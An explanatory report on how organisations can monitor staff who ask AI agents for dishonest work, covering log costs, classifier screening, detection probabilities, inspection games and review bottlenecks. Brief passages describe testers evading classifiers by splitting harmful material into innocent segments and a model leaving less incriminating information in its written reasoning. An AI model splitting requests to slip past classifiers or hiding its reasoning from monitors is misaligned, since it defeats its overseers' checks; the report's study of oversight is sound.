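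An employer would have a much weaker argument for having people read everything. The ICO gives the example of a recruitment agency that suspects workers of passing secrets to a competitor. The agency uses itemised call records to narrow down the suspects, then monitors only those people more closely. An employer that did the same with requests to AI agents would leave most of them unread, even if it had enough people to read them all. Regulation sometimes requires more monitoring. For example, a finance company may have to record calls under its regulator's rules, but it should record only what the rules require.

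This guidance comes from one country, and the ICO is reviewing part of it after a 2025 change in the law. It also gives little support for monitoring the manager's personal laptop, because the ICO considers monitoring particularly intrusive when workers use their own devices.

### The price of logs and software checks

Sources disagree about whether an organisation can afford complete logs. Srikumar and Nguyen argue, without giving a figure, that if a bank recorded every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents, keeping and processing the data would become impractically expensive. Anthropic doesn't charge for its new safeguards, but a customer that stores its own logs pays its cloud provider to store the data and move it in and out. According to Metz, Anthropic expects these fees to be "immaterial" compared with what customers already spend on cloud storage.

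By a rough estimate, storage is the smaller expense. A log of 7,230 words takes up about 43 kilobytes as plain text, so ten thousand of them a day for 30 days would come to about 13 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Real records can be far larger, since they may include every document the agent opened, but even logs a hundred times this size would take up only about 1.3 terabytes. The rest of the work, such as collecting records from several suppliers, keeping them searchable and paying engineers to maintain the system, would probably cost more.

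Software that checks the records also costs money, though much less than it used to. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, described in 2025, screened users' prompts and the model's answers for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks, meaning attempts to get round a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

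A later version judged each answer together with the question that produced it. This more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks in human testing, but it needed 50% more computing. The current system avoids most of that extra computing by working in two stages. The first stage checks all traffic and needs very little computing, because it reuses calculations the model made while producing its answer. Only exchanges that look suspicious go on to a more powerful classifier, which needs more computing. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computing needed for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

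An employer might not be able to check for dishonest requests at that price. The cheap first stage needs access to the model's internal calculations, which only the company running the model has. An employer would have to run a separate classifier on the text or ask that company to add a check for business fraud. Dishonest requests would also be harder to detect. A request for help making a nerve agent is recognisable in almost any setting, but "get the quarterly figure up" is harmless from most managers.

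OpenAI has gone further by checking every use of GPT-6 Astra outside the company that involves tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. The system is similar to the one OpenAI uses for its internal agents. It checks for misbehaviour by the model, so it isn't designed to catch a user who asks for something dishonest and gets it.

Providers can also save money or time by checking less, or later. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, reports that OpenAI's Safety Reasoner uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide what to assess, and sometimes runs separately from the answer so that users don't have to wait. A check that finishes after the answer may catch the sales manager's request only after the dates have changed. Anthropic's testers also got past its classifiers by breaking harmful material into innocent-looking segments,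 much like the principal in Tomašev and colleagues' framework who splits up an illicit job.

### The human agent as a witness

Companies used to have a person read every delegated request without paying extra for it. If the sales manager wanted fourteen booking dates changed, he had to ask a clerk, who had to read the request to carry it out. The 500 hours of reading in the example above would have been an unnoticed part of people's jobs. When an AI agent replaces the clerk, the company saves the clerk's time, but no person reads the requests unless the company pays for that separately.

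The clerk could also refuse, as many of the human agents did in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, and might then mention the request to a colleague or remember it when an auditor asked. The clerk was never an independent observer, and one who had gone along with the request would have good reason to keep quiet. Still, the company has lost a witness who was present at every delegation.

Some AI delegations still involve a person other than the principal, but the available figures don't show how many. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the tool calls in its sample had a human in the loop in some way, ranging from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones. These are upper limits because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, and they also include principals who approve their own agents' actions.

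The best reply is that a typed instruction is better evidence than a clerk's memory. It preserves the exact words, while a clerk may forget them or misreport them to protect a job. A saved prompt might settle an investigation quickly, so a company with good logs may be better able to work out what happened than it was with clerks.

That depends on the log still existing. Suppose the manager has the dates changed in early October and the auditor starts asking questions in January. If the provider deletes its records after 30 days, its copy disappeared in November, and the auditor can see the prompt only if the company kept its own copy. The clerk would probably still work there and could be questioned. A log may also preserve the request better than the reasons behind the agent's actions. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written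 reasoning.

The clerk also reads the request before anything has happened, while a log can prevent harm only if a person or software checks it before the agent acts. This matters most when the harm, such as a shareholder's loss, is hard to undo. An agent that refuses can provide some of the protection a clerk would, though it may refuse without telling anyone. OpenAI reports that Astra acts more safely than its predecessor when asked to commit fraud.

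### How many organisations monitor their agents

The figures on monitoring come mostly from companies that sell it. Elastic, which supplies monitoring software, sponsored a survey that asked organisations about their language-model applications, a broader category than agents. Elastic reports that 85% planned to monitor these applications, but only 8% had finished setting this up, while 36% were working on it and 41% hadn't started.

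New Relic, another supplier, asked about agents specifically. According to the business site Under30CEO, 44% of the 2,575 people in New Relic's 2026 survey monitored their agentic systems. Among the 278 respondents in financial services, 38% did, and 22% ran agents with no monitoring at all. The previous year's edition, *Observability Forecast 2025 Report* (2025), was based on a survey of 1,700 IT and engineering staff and managers that New Relic ran with Enterprise Technology Research, a research firm.

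The gap between 8% and 44% is probably smaller than it looks. Elastic's respondents who had finished or were still working on it also add up to 44%. That may be a coincidence, since the surveys asked different people about different systems, but New Relic's respondents may well have counted partial monitoring. Both companies benefit if readers think they are behind, so the figures for unmonitored agents deserve some caution, as does the forecast by New Relic's respondents that 77% would monitor their agents within a year.

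A more basic problem is that these companies use "monitoring" so broadly that an organisation could truthfully answer yes to either survey even if no person or software ever checked an instruction for dishonesty. Elastic mentions tracking tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and New Relic's results cover how quickly teams find and fix outages. The surveys measure how many organisations can see whether their agents are working. The share that would notice the sales manager's request is presumably much lower.

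Spending on agents is also rising, so there is more to monitor. Dynatrace, another monitoring supplier, surveyed 919 senior leaders involved with agents at large enterprises for *The pulse of agentic AI in 2026* (2026). Current budgets for agents averaged $2 million to $5 million, and nearly half of the leaders expected to spend another $2 million to $5 million in the coming year.

### What "full observability" can mean

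A company can realistically log every delegation that goes through its own systems. It would have to supply the agent, run it through accounts it controls, record what the tools did as well as what the model wrote, and keep the records long enough for an auditor to use them. Software could then check every record, but it would miss anything it cannot recognise.

Even complete logging by a company would miss requests made through personal accounts and models on private laptops, and a dishonest manager may know that. A chatbot at home can suggest how to disguise fourteen late orders, but it can't change them in the company's database, so he would have to do that himself, under his own login. Complete logging would therefore cover requests that need access to company systems better than it would cover requests for advice.

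People can't realistically read every delegation at this volume. A reader who spends three minutes on each one gets through 160 in an eight-hour day, or 1.6% of 10,000. Five full-time readers, a large team for a company of 1,000 people, would cover 8%. The other 9,200 would be read only by the people who made them.

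## How partial observation affects detection and deterrence

Suppose the 1,000-person company hires a small team to read a random 5% of the 10,000 tasks its staff delegate to AI agents each day. The company wants to know how many dishonest requests the team will catch, and whether the sales manager will still make them.

### The chance of catching one request

To catch the manager's request to backdate fourteen orders, an observer has to see it, recognise it as unethical and report it. The catch probability, written π, is the chance that all of this happens:

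π = q × s × f

Here q is coverage, s is the recognition rate and f is the flagging rate. With invented values of 5%, 80% and 50%, π = 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%. Out of 100 requests like the manager's, observers would read five on average, recognise four of them and report two.

Because the terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles π. The company could raise π to 4% by hiring twice as many readers, or by persuading its existing readers to report everything they recognise, which might cost much less. Perfect recognition would only raise π to 2.5%. The comparison depends on the invented starting values, but when many observers don't report what they recognise, hiring more of them is an expensive way to increase detection.

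A manager who keeps making dishonest requests runs a larger risk of being caught. Each request has a 98% chance of going undetected, so the chance that fifty in a row go undetected is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. Observers therefore have about a 64% chance of catching him at least once. His chance of being caught passes 50% at the thirty-fifth request. If he cheats only once a quarter, his risk over three years is about 22%.

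One report can also expose earlier misconduct, because a company that still has its logs can go back through the manager's other requests. Reading 5% of delegations may therefore eventually uncover far more than 2% of his misconduct. This is a good reason to keep complete logs even when nobody has time to read them.

### When the requests are not independent

The 64% figure assumes that every request has the same 2% chance, whatever happened to the others. That is roughly right if a program picks individual delegations at random and many different people read them, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

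Suppose the company instead picks 50 of its 1,000 employees and reads everything they delegate. Coverage is still 5%, and a single dishonest request still has a 2% chance of being reported. But after fifty such requests, the manager's overall risk is about 5% rather than 64%, because observers will almost certainly catch him if he is one of the 50 employees but won't see any of his requests, however many he makes, if he isn't.

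There may still be a case for concentrating observation on one manager. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) reviews a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour about an inspector with two parties to watch. If each extra unit of effort spent on one party raises the chance of detection by more than the last, the inspector should pick one at random and concentrate on it. If extra effort has diminishing returns, the inspector should split it between them. Either could hold for AI delegations. A reader who has seen ten of a manager's requests will probably understand the eleventh better, which favours concentrating, but may also have learned most of what there is to learn, which favours splitting.

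Detections also aren't independent when the same weakness recurs. Suppose the manager always words his request the same way, and one compliance officer reads the whole sample. The officer either sees through that wording every time (an 80% chance) or never does, and is either willing to report this manager (a 50% chance) or isn't. The chance of catching the manager over fifty requests is then about 37%, and it can't exceed 40% however many he makes. Rotating the readers would help, since a second officer might notice what the first missed or be less afraid of the manager.

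### What a clean sample proves

After six days the team has read 3,000 randomly chosen delegations and found nothing unethical. The team can't conclude from this sample that the company has no problem.

In the 1990s, some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that the risk could still be above zero. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than about 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. For 3,000 delegations in which the event has not happened, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000.

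The rule gives the highest true rate at which a clean sample would still have about a 5% chance. If the rate is p, the chance that n random delegations contain no unethical request is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n × p reaches 3. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, for example, a sample of 3,000 would be clean about 5% of the time, and at higher rates it would be clean less often.

All this assumes that readers miss nothing. If they recognise only 80% of unethical requests, their 3,000 readings are equivalent to 2,400 perfect ones, and the limit rises to 1 in 800. If they also report only half of the requests they recognise, and the company counts only reports, the limit rises to 1 in 400.

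The company's staff make 10,000 delegations a day, so even the 1 in 800 limit allows about a dozen unethical requests daily. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, perfect readers would need a clean sample of 30,000 delegations, which would take 1,500 hours to read at three minutes each.

A clean sample is also weak evidence about any one person. Suppose the sales manager makes 50 unethical requests in a month when the company's staff make 200,000 delegations, and everyone else is honest, so the rate is 1 in 4,000. If the team reads 3,000 of those delegations and recognises 80% of the unethical ones, it has about a 55% chance of finding none of the manager's. The rule bounds the rate of misconduct and ignores how much harm each case does, so fifty requests that ruin a customer count the same as fifty that pad an expense claim.

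The sample must also be random and drawn from everything the company wants to know about. If the company samples only its own systems, it learns nothing about what the manager types into a chatbot at home, however many samples show no problem.

### Vague requests are harder to catch

The example uses one recognition rate for all unethical requests, but in practice the rate surely varies with how the principal gives the instruction. The profit dial, which drew the most cheating in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, would also give an observer the least evidence, because the record would show only a setting.

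If observers recognise 20% of vague unethical requests and the other values stay the same, π falls to 0.5%. A manager who makes fifty such requests then has a 22% chance of being caught at least once, down from 64%. A company that tested its observers on blatant examples, such as "book the October orders in September", might conclude that they recognise 80% of the unethical requests they see. If three-quarters of the real requests were vague, they would recognise only 35%.

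Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easier for principals to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret an instruction. Requiring people to spell out the method should reduce cheating and make any request to cheat easier for an observer to recognise. But people often use an agent because they don't want to spell out the method. A company probably can't require this for every delegation, but it might be able to for tasks involving its accounts.

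### The whistleblower result at lower coverage

In the experiment by Purcell and colleagues, flagging removed the extra harm from AI delegation when observers could see every instruction they were asked to judge. To see how partial observation changes this result, suppose that without observers, AI delegation causes 100 units of harm and human delegation causes 60. Suppose also that at full coverage, flags cancel half of the harm under AI delegation but only one-sixth under human delegation, because observers flag worse requests more often and AI delegation produces more of them. Both totals fall to 50, so the extra harm from AI delegation disappears, as it did in the experiment.

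If observers see only a random share of the requests, they cancel only that share of what they would have cancelled:

| Coverage | Harm, AI delegation | Harm, human delegation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 5% | 97.5 | 59.5 | 38 |
| 20% | 90 | 58 | 32 |
| 50% | 75 | 55 | 20 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |

At 20% coverage, observers still flag more under AI delegation and treat the two kinds of delegation equally, but four-fifths of the gap returns. At 5% coverage, the result is almost the same as with no observers.

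The table also assumes that observers see the same share of both kinds of delegation, which is doubtful. In an office, people overhear requests made to a human and get copied in on them. If observers saw half of the delegations to humans and 5% of those to AI agents, the harm would be 55 for humans and 97.5 for AI agents. The gap would then be 42.5, wider than with no observers.

Observers might instead see a larger share of AI delegation than of human delegation, since instructions to AI agents are typed and easier to collect. If they still saw 5% of human delegation, they would need to see about 81% of AI delegation for it to do no more harm than human delegation. No team of human readers will read that much, so in this example the result holds only if something other than people does most of the observing.

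Both calculations hold people's behaviour fixed, as if principals would make the same requests whether or not anyone was watching.

### When a dishonest request pays

Suppose the manager cares only about money. He gains g if his request goes through unnoticed. If observers catch him, he loses the gain and suffers a further penalty F, such as a fine or the loss of his job. On average, the request pays when

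(1 − π)g > πF

He expects to keep (1 − π) × g and to lose π × F, so deterring him requires a penalty F larger than g × (1 − π)/π. At a catch probability π of 2%, that is 49 times the gain g. If backdating the orders earns him a $2,000 bonus, the penalty must exceed $98,000.

| Catch probability | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain | For a $2,000 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | $398,000 |
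| 2% | 49 | $98,000 |
| 4% | 24 | $48,000 |
| 10% | 9 | $18,000 |
| 40% | 1.5 | $3,000 |

The 40% row shows the detection rate if the company read everything, recognition stayed at 80% and flagging stayed at 50%. Even then, the company would need to punish the manager as well as take back his bonus.

Losing a job could easily cost a manager $98,000, so deterrence is possible even with low coverage. But a report doesn't always lead to dismissal. If the company dismisses one in four of the people its observers report and only cancels the others' bonuses, dismissal would have to cost the manager $392,000 to have the same effect.

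In the experiment by Purcell and colleagues, a flag only cancelled the principal's gain from the request. With no further penalty (F = 0), making the request is profitable on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 100%, because a principal who is caught ends up no worse off than if he had not asked. Flags of this kind repair the harm when someone sees the request, but they give a principal who cares only about money no reason to stop asking.

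Cancelling gains works better if the company can cancel all of them. Suppose that after catching the manager once, the company searches the logs and recovers every bonus he has obtained this way. Each new request then puts his earlier gains at risk. At a 2% catch probability, he should stop after about 49 successful requests, even if repayment is the only penalty. With an extra penalty of 20 times the gain from one request, he should stop after about 29. Both limits still allow a lot of backdating, but they are better than no limit.

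Most people care about honesty as well as money. When participants in the die-roll experiments reported their own rolls, about 95% were honest, although they faced no financial penalty for lying. We can add a term m to the right side of the condition for the discomfort of asking for something dishonest. For most people m is apparently larger than a few cents, and penalties have to deter only those for whom it is small compared with the gain. A vague interface seems to reduce both m and π, which makes the request more attractive.

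Deterrence depends on the manager's own estimate of π, which may be wrong. Kolokoltsov and colleagues model a population in which people don't calculate at all, but look at how others are doing and copy whatever seems to work. In a sales team like that, seeing one colleague keep a bonus he shouldn't have could undo much of the deterrence, and seeing one dismissed could restore it.

### The inspection game

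So far coverage has been a fixed number, but the company chooses it, and reading costs money. Game theorists study this situation as an inspection game, in which one side would like to break a rule and the other would rather not pay to check. Kolokoltsov and colleagues give a simple version. Here it is with the manager and the company as the players, and with the manager's payoff first in each cell:

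| | Company reads | Company doesn't read |
|---|---|---|
| Manager cheats | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Manager is honest | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the company always reads, the manager stays honest and the company wastes its money, but if it stops reading, he cheats and it should start again. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. The company reads two-thirds of the time, so the manager gains nothing on average by cheating. He cheats a quarter of the time, so reading and not reading are equally good for the company.

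In a fuller version, the inspector can miss things. Solving the deterrence condition for coverage, in the terms used here, shows that the manager is indifferent when coverage is g/[s × f × (g + F)]. With a $2,000 bonus, a $98,000 penalty, 80% recognition and 50% flagging, that is 5%.

In this game, oddly, heavier penalties change how often the authorities enforce a rule but not how often people break it, a result Kolokoltsov and colleagues attribute to Tsebelis. If the company doubles the penalty, it can deter the manager with about half as much reading, so it cuts the reading, and he cheats as often as before. This doesn't hold in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' own version, because their inspector keeps the fine and so has more reason to inspect when fines are large. An employer gains little from dismissing a manager, so Tsebelis's version seems closer to the case here. A company that announces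 dismissal for dishonest delegation may be tempted to reassign its readers.

The company can escape this cycle if it can commit to a monitoring rate in advance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes an inspector who acts as a leader by announcing a strategy and committing to it. If the manager believes that the company will read slightly more than 5% of delegations regardless of his behavior, his best choice is to be honest. The company might make its commitment credible by having a program pick the sample and an outside auditor confirm that someone has read it.

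### Why random checks work better than predictable ones

Suppose the company can afford only one thorough check on the manager in the last two weeks of the quarter, and he would cheat at most once. He gains $2,000 if he gets away with it, but ends up $2,000 worse off if the check falls in the week he cheats. If the company always checks in the same week, he will cheat in the other and keep the money.

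If the company tosses a coin to decide when to make its one check, a manager who can tell when the check has happened gains $1,000 on average by waiting. Half of the time the company checks in the first week, and he is then free to cheat. The other half, he sees that the check is still to come and stays honest. The company does better to check in the first week with probability one-third, because he then expects only about $667, whether he cheats at once or waits.

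This is the smallest case of a game that Dresher designed to study arms-reduction treaties, in which an inspector spreads a limited number of visits over a longer period and the other side can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) gives explicit solutions for a more general version. If the inspector can commit to the random plan, the other side obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain, but can break them undetected once none are left. Similarly, a compliance officer who reads fifty delegations a month and is known to finish by the 20th of the month leaves the remaining days unchecked. Checking each delegation with a 5% chance avoids this problem because there is no known point after which checks stop.

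An employer reading logs also has an advantage over an arms inspector, because the employer can read a manager's requests without the manager knowing when. If he can't tell whether the check has already happened, choosing its week by coin toss means that cheating in either week gains him nothing on average. UK employers have to tell workers about monitoring, but they can announce a policy without announcing each reading.

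### Certain audits in Indonesian villages

Real officials respond to monitoring much less sharply than the money-minded manager would. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) provides the best evidence, from a randomised experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of being audited by the government's audit agency. Before construction began, Olken had some villages told that the agency would certainly audit them and read out its findings at an open village meeting.

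To measure theft, Olken compared each village's reported spending with an independent estimate of the road's cost. Engineers dug core samples to find out how much sand, rock and gravel the road contained, and surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some material always blows away or sinks in, so he also had four short test roads built to see how much would go missing without theft.

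In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of spending on the main road items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit for certain. Olken estimates the reduction at about eight percentage points, or 30% of the original level. The estimate for the road alone falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the estimate that includes smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls is significant. Results did not differ significantly between villages that auditors had already visited during construction and those due for an audit only afterwards, so the threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction.

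More than two-thirds of the money that went missing at 4% coverage therefore still went missing at 100%. Olken's explanation fits the formula for catch probability, in which coverage is only one term. The auditors found at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural. Half of the villages hadn't kept the daily expenditure ledger properly, and 38% hadn't followed the rules for buying materials. Olken found that villages with worse paperwork had more money missing, but a missing receipt doesn't prove theft. Someone reading the sales manager's log may likewise be able to show that he skipped an approval but not that he meant to deceive anyone.

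The effect of audits also depended on the penalty. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, and they mostly feared embarrassment and losing the next election. Where the village head faced an election within two years, Olken's estimates imply that audits would cut missing spending to about 6%.

Olken also tried to get more villagers to monitor the projects. He sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some villages added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points on average, which could have been due to chance. In villages that received only invitations, however, missing spending on wages fell by 14 to 22 points, depending on the estimation method. Olken suggests that villagers had a personal reason to speak up about wages, because some of the stolen money was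 their own pay, whereas they could leave complaints about sand and gravel to others. This is discouraging for AI delegation, where the people who lose from a dishonest request are often outsiders who never see it.

Official monitoring may also discourage unofficial monitoring. Building on the same experiment, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) found in *Monitoring Corruption* that the invitations and forms had a large effect in villages without an audit and none in villages with one. In the terms used here, raising q lowered f. If the company doubled its coverage to 10% but its staff reported half as often because they assumed compliance was dealing with the problem, π would still be 2%.

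### Misconduct that moves out of sight

Olken's auditors checked the accounts and the construction site but didn't ask who had got jobs on the project. Relatives of village officials were eight percentage points more likely to have worked on the road for pay in the audited villages than in the other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. These are big increases, since only about 30% of households had any such work. Olken cautiously interprets this as officials replacing theft with favours for their families. He allows that officials might have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well, but the audits did not lead to more jobs for villagers with many other social connections.

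In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) tracked this kind of adaptation week by week. Chile bans the sale of hake, a cheap and badly overfished species, every September while it breeds. The researchers randomized which outdoor markets government inspectors visited, how often they went, and whether their schedule was predictable. They then sent mystery shoppers to try to buy hake.

Inspections reduced illegal hake sales but didn't end them. Vendors rotate between markets on a fixed weekly pattern. Those who faced a predictable inspection schedule learned it and moved their sales to other days and markets. Some stopped displaying hake but still sold it to customers who asked. Predictable inspections became less effective over the month.

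Frequent inspections were also less effective than infrequent ones. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this with a model in which a vendor learns more from each visit about how often inspectors come and where they don't look, such as the coolers at the back of the stall. Once she knows enough, hiding the fish becomes worth the effort. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak conclude that an inspector should hold back some effort even when inspections cost almost nothing.

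The lesson applies only partly to AI delegation, because a manager may never know that someone has read his log, whereas a fish vendor meets the inspector. The manager learns mainly from the cases that get reported. If a colleague is disciplined for writing "book the October orders in September", everyone else learns to write something vaguer. A manager would learn much faster from software that blocked requests on the spot, since he could reword a request until it got through.

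Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak mention two other cases. When Ecuador's tax authority got better information about firms' revenues, the firms reported higher costs to match, and their tax payments stayed the same. A scheme for monitoring nurses' attendance worked at first, but health officials undermined it, and within 18 months it was useless.

A company can mistake displacement for deterrence because both reduce reports. Suppose staff make 200 dishonest requests a month through company systems, and observers report 2% of them, or four. After the company publicises its monitoring, half of those requests move to personal chatbots. Reports fall to two a month, and the company concludes that its monitoring is working, although staff make as many dishonest requests as before. Misconduct that has to pass through the sales database can't move so easily, and the company could check that data against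 evidence the manager doesn't control, as Olken did with his core samples. For example, the customers' own records would show when they placed the fourteen orders.

### Blame when a machine did the work

Deterrence also depends on how people treat the person they catch. If they blame the machine instead, F shrinks, and they may not report the person at all. *Blame the Machine?*, a study of algorithms in personnel management, summarises earlier research on human intermediaries that gives some reason to expect this. In that research, people affected by an unwelcome decision blamed whoever carried it out more than whoever was responsible for it, and some people deliberately left the lying to their subordinates.

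*Hiding Behind Machines* tested whether a machine can serve the same purpose. At a German university, 149 participants solved ten visual logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine someone else's bonus. For about half, the agent was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The computer drew one answer at random, and the other person received the bonus only if it was correct. That person could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and had to say in advance how much for each combination of choice and result.

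After a wrong answer, people who had delegated to the algorithm received an average of €1.30, significantly more than the €0.85 received by people who had relied on their own work. In the group with human agents, the averages were €0.83 for those who had delegated and €0.73 for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the answer was right, delegating did not significantly change the amount people received with either kind of agent.

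The evidence for leniency is fairly thin. On average, people rewarded the decision-maker even after a failure, so the "punishment" that delegators escaped was a smaller reward. The researchers also tested the benefit of delegating separately for machine and human agents, and didn't test whether it was larger with a machine. A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't establish that. Participants didn't seem to expect leniency either, since the share who delegated to an algorithm (56%) wasn't significantly different from the share who delegated to a person (46%).

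These results do not necessarily contradict those of Purcell and colleagues, whose observers were as likely to flag a given request to an AI as an equally unethical request to a human, because the two experiments asked people to judge different things. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, nobody had been dishonest. The decision-maker had trusted an agent that made a mistake, and people can reasonably think they have less control over a program's mistakes than over their own. Purcell and colleagues' observers saw a principal ask for profit at the expense of accuracy, which is deliberate whether the request goes to a human or an AI.

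The two findings are consistent if people are lenient about machine errors and strict about dishonest instructions. The sales manager would then want his misconduct to look like an error. If an auditor who has only the sales figures notices in January that fourteen October orders carry September dates, the manager can say the agent must have misread them, and the auditor may well believe him.

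## What human observers cost a delegated workflow

The manager couldn't blame the agent if a compliance officer had read his instruction before the agent changed any dates. But the officer doesn't know in advance which instructions are dishonest, so she would have to hold up honest ones too, and each delay costs the company something.

The company pays a human observer for the time she spends reading. The task also sits idle until she gets to it, often for much longer than the reading takes. If she has other work, each request breaks her concentration, and she needs time to get back to that work. People who hand over or approve a task may also go on worrying about it, because they still have to answer for the result.

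*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of agents that ask a busy person questions, with separate costs for delay, interruption and the person's time. An unfinished task adds a cost in every period, and the cost is higher for urgent tasks. Each question adds an interruption cost, and each answer adds a cost for the time it takes to give. If an agent withdraws a question before the person reaches it, nobody spends time answering, but the interruption has already happened. The agents ask because they need information, not because anyone suspects their principal, but an observer's review would create the same kinds of cost. Separating these costs is useful because a company can often lower one only by raising another.

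### Reviewing before or after the work

A human checkpoint delays the work. If the reviewer reads the log afterwards instead, the company still pays for the reviewer's labour, but the principal gets the result straight away.

That labour can be small compared with the time delegation saves. If staff delegate 10,000 tasks a day and each saves 15 minutes, the total saving is 2,500 hours. Reading a random 5% of the tasks, at three minutes each, takes 25 hours, or 1% of the saving. Reading all of them would take a fifth of it, if the company could find enough readers. Compliance officers probably earn more than the average employee, so the share would be somewhat higher in money than in hours.

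Reviewing an agent's work afterwards can prevent harm only while the result is reversible. The company can restore fourteen booking dates until it publishes its accounts, so someone who reads the sample within a few days might protect shareholders without delaying any tasks. But an email that threatens a customer does harm as soon as the agent sends it, so a later review cannot prevent that harm.

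### How much speed a checkpoint takes back

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes and an agent 5 minutes, so the agent is 12 times as fast. If a reviewer then spends 10 minutes on the work before anyone can use it, the whole process takes 15 minutes and is only 4 times as fast as the person.

A faster agent doesn't help much. If the agent needed one minute, the process would take 11 minutes and be about 5.5 times as fast. Even if it needed no time at all, the process would still take 10 minutes and be only 6 times as fast. If review takes a fraction r of the time the job used to take, delegation can't speed the job up by more than a factor of 1/r, however fast the agent becomes.

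The limit is looser if only some tasks have to wait:

| Share of tasks that wait for review | Average time per task | Speed compared with a person | Speed if the agent took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 minutes | 12 times | no limit |
| 5% | 5.5 minutes | 10.9 times | 120 times |
| 20% | 7 minutes | 8.6 times | 30 times |
| 50% | 10 minutes | 6 times | 12 times |
| 100% | 15 minutes | 4 times | 6 times |

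Each checkpoint takes away a larger share of a faster agent's speed. At 20% coverage, review cuts today's agent from 12 times a person's speed to 8.6 times, and would limit even an instant agent to 30 times.

These comparisons assume that nobody reviewed the work when a person did it. If someone already spent 10 minutes checking the person's work, the job used to take 70 minutes and now takes 15, which is 4.7 times as fast. The review takes as long as it did before, but it is more noticeable because the rest of the job takes less time.

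### The queue in front of the reviewer

The reviewer spends 10 minutes on each case, but cases also wait while she finishes earlier ones. She can handle μ = 6 cases an hour. If λ cases arrive an hour, the standard formula for a simple queue gives an average time from arrival to decision of 1/(μ − λ) hours, including the review.

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of her time in use | Average time per case |
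|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 67% | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours |
| 5.9 | 98% | 10 hours |

With six or more cases an hour, the queue keeps growing. Even at five an hour, the 5-minute task takes 65 minutes on average, slightly longer than a person would need to do it by hand. The company still saves labour, since 10 minutes of review replace an hour of work, but someone with a deadline would do better not to delegate.

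The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, that some reviews take much longer than others, and that one reviewer takes cases in order. Delays can be shorter in real queues. If every review took exactly 10 minutes, the average time per case, including waiting, would be 35 minutes rather than an hour at five cases an hour. Two reviewers sharing a single queue of ten cases an hour would average about 33 minutes per case, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. But delays still rise steeply either way as the reviewers approach full capacity.

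A company that tries to keep its reviewers busy will therefore make everyone else wait. The reviewer who receives three cases an hour is idle for half of her day, and that idle time makes a 20-minute turnaround possible.

### What one company did when its output doubled

Programmers have long used checkpoints and kept good records of them. A developer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, which colleagues usually review before it goes in. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

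The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and the total number more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled. The company could have hired more reviewers or let the queue grow, but mostly it sent less of the work to people:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
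|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The review queue grew for a while. At the worst point, one pull request in ten took longer than about 66 hours from the first saved change to the final decision. That figure later fell because more pull requests were decided without a written comment from a person, not because people reviewed faster. Among pull requests that drew a written comment, the equivalent figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

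AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a final decision than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. He and colleagues caution that the company decided which changes to label as AI-written, so the extra time may come from some other difference, such as complexity. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so most firms probably won't see output rise this much. A smaller increase might still cause the same bottleneck at firms whose reviewers have less time to spare.

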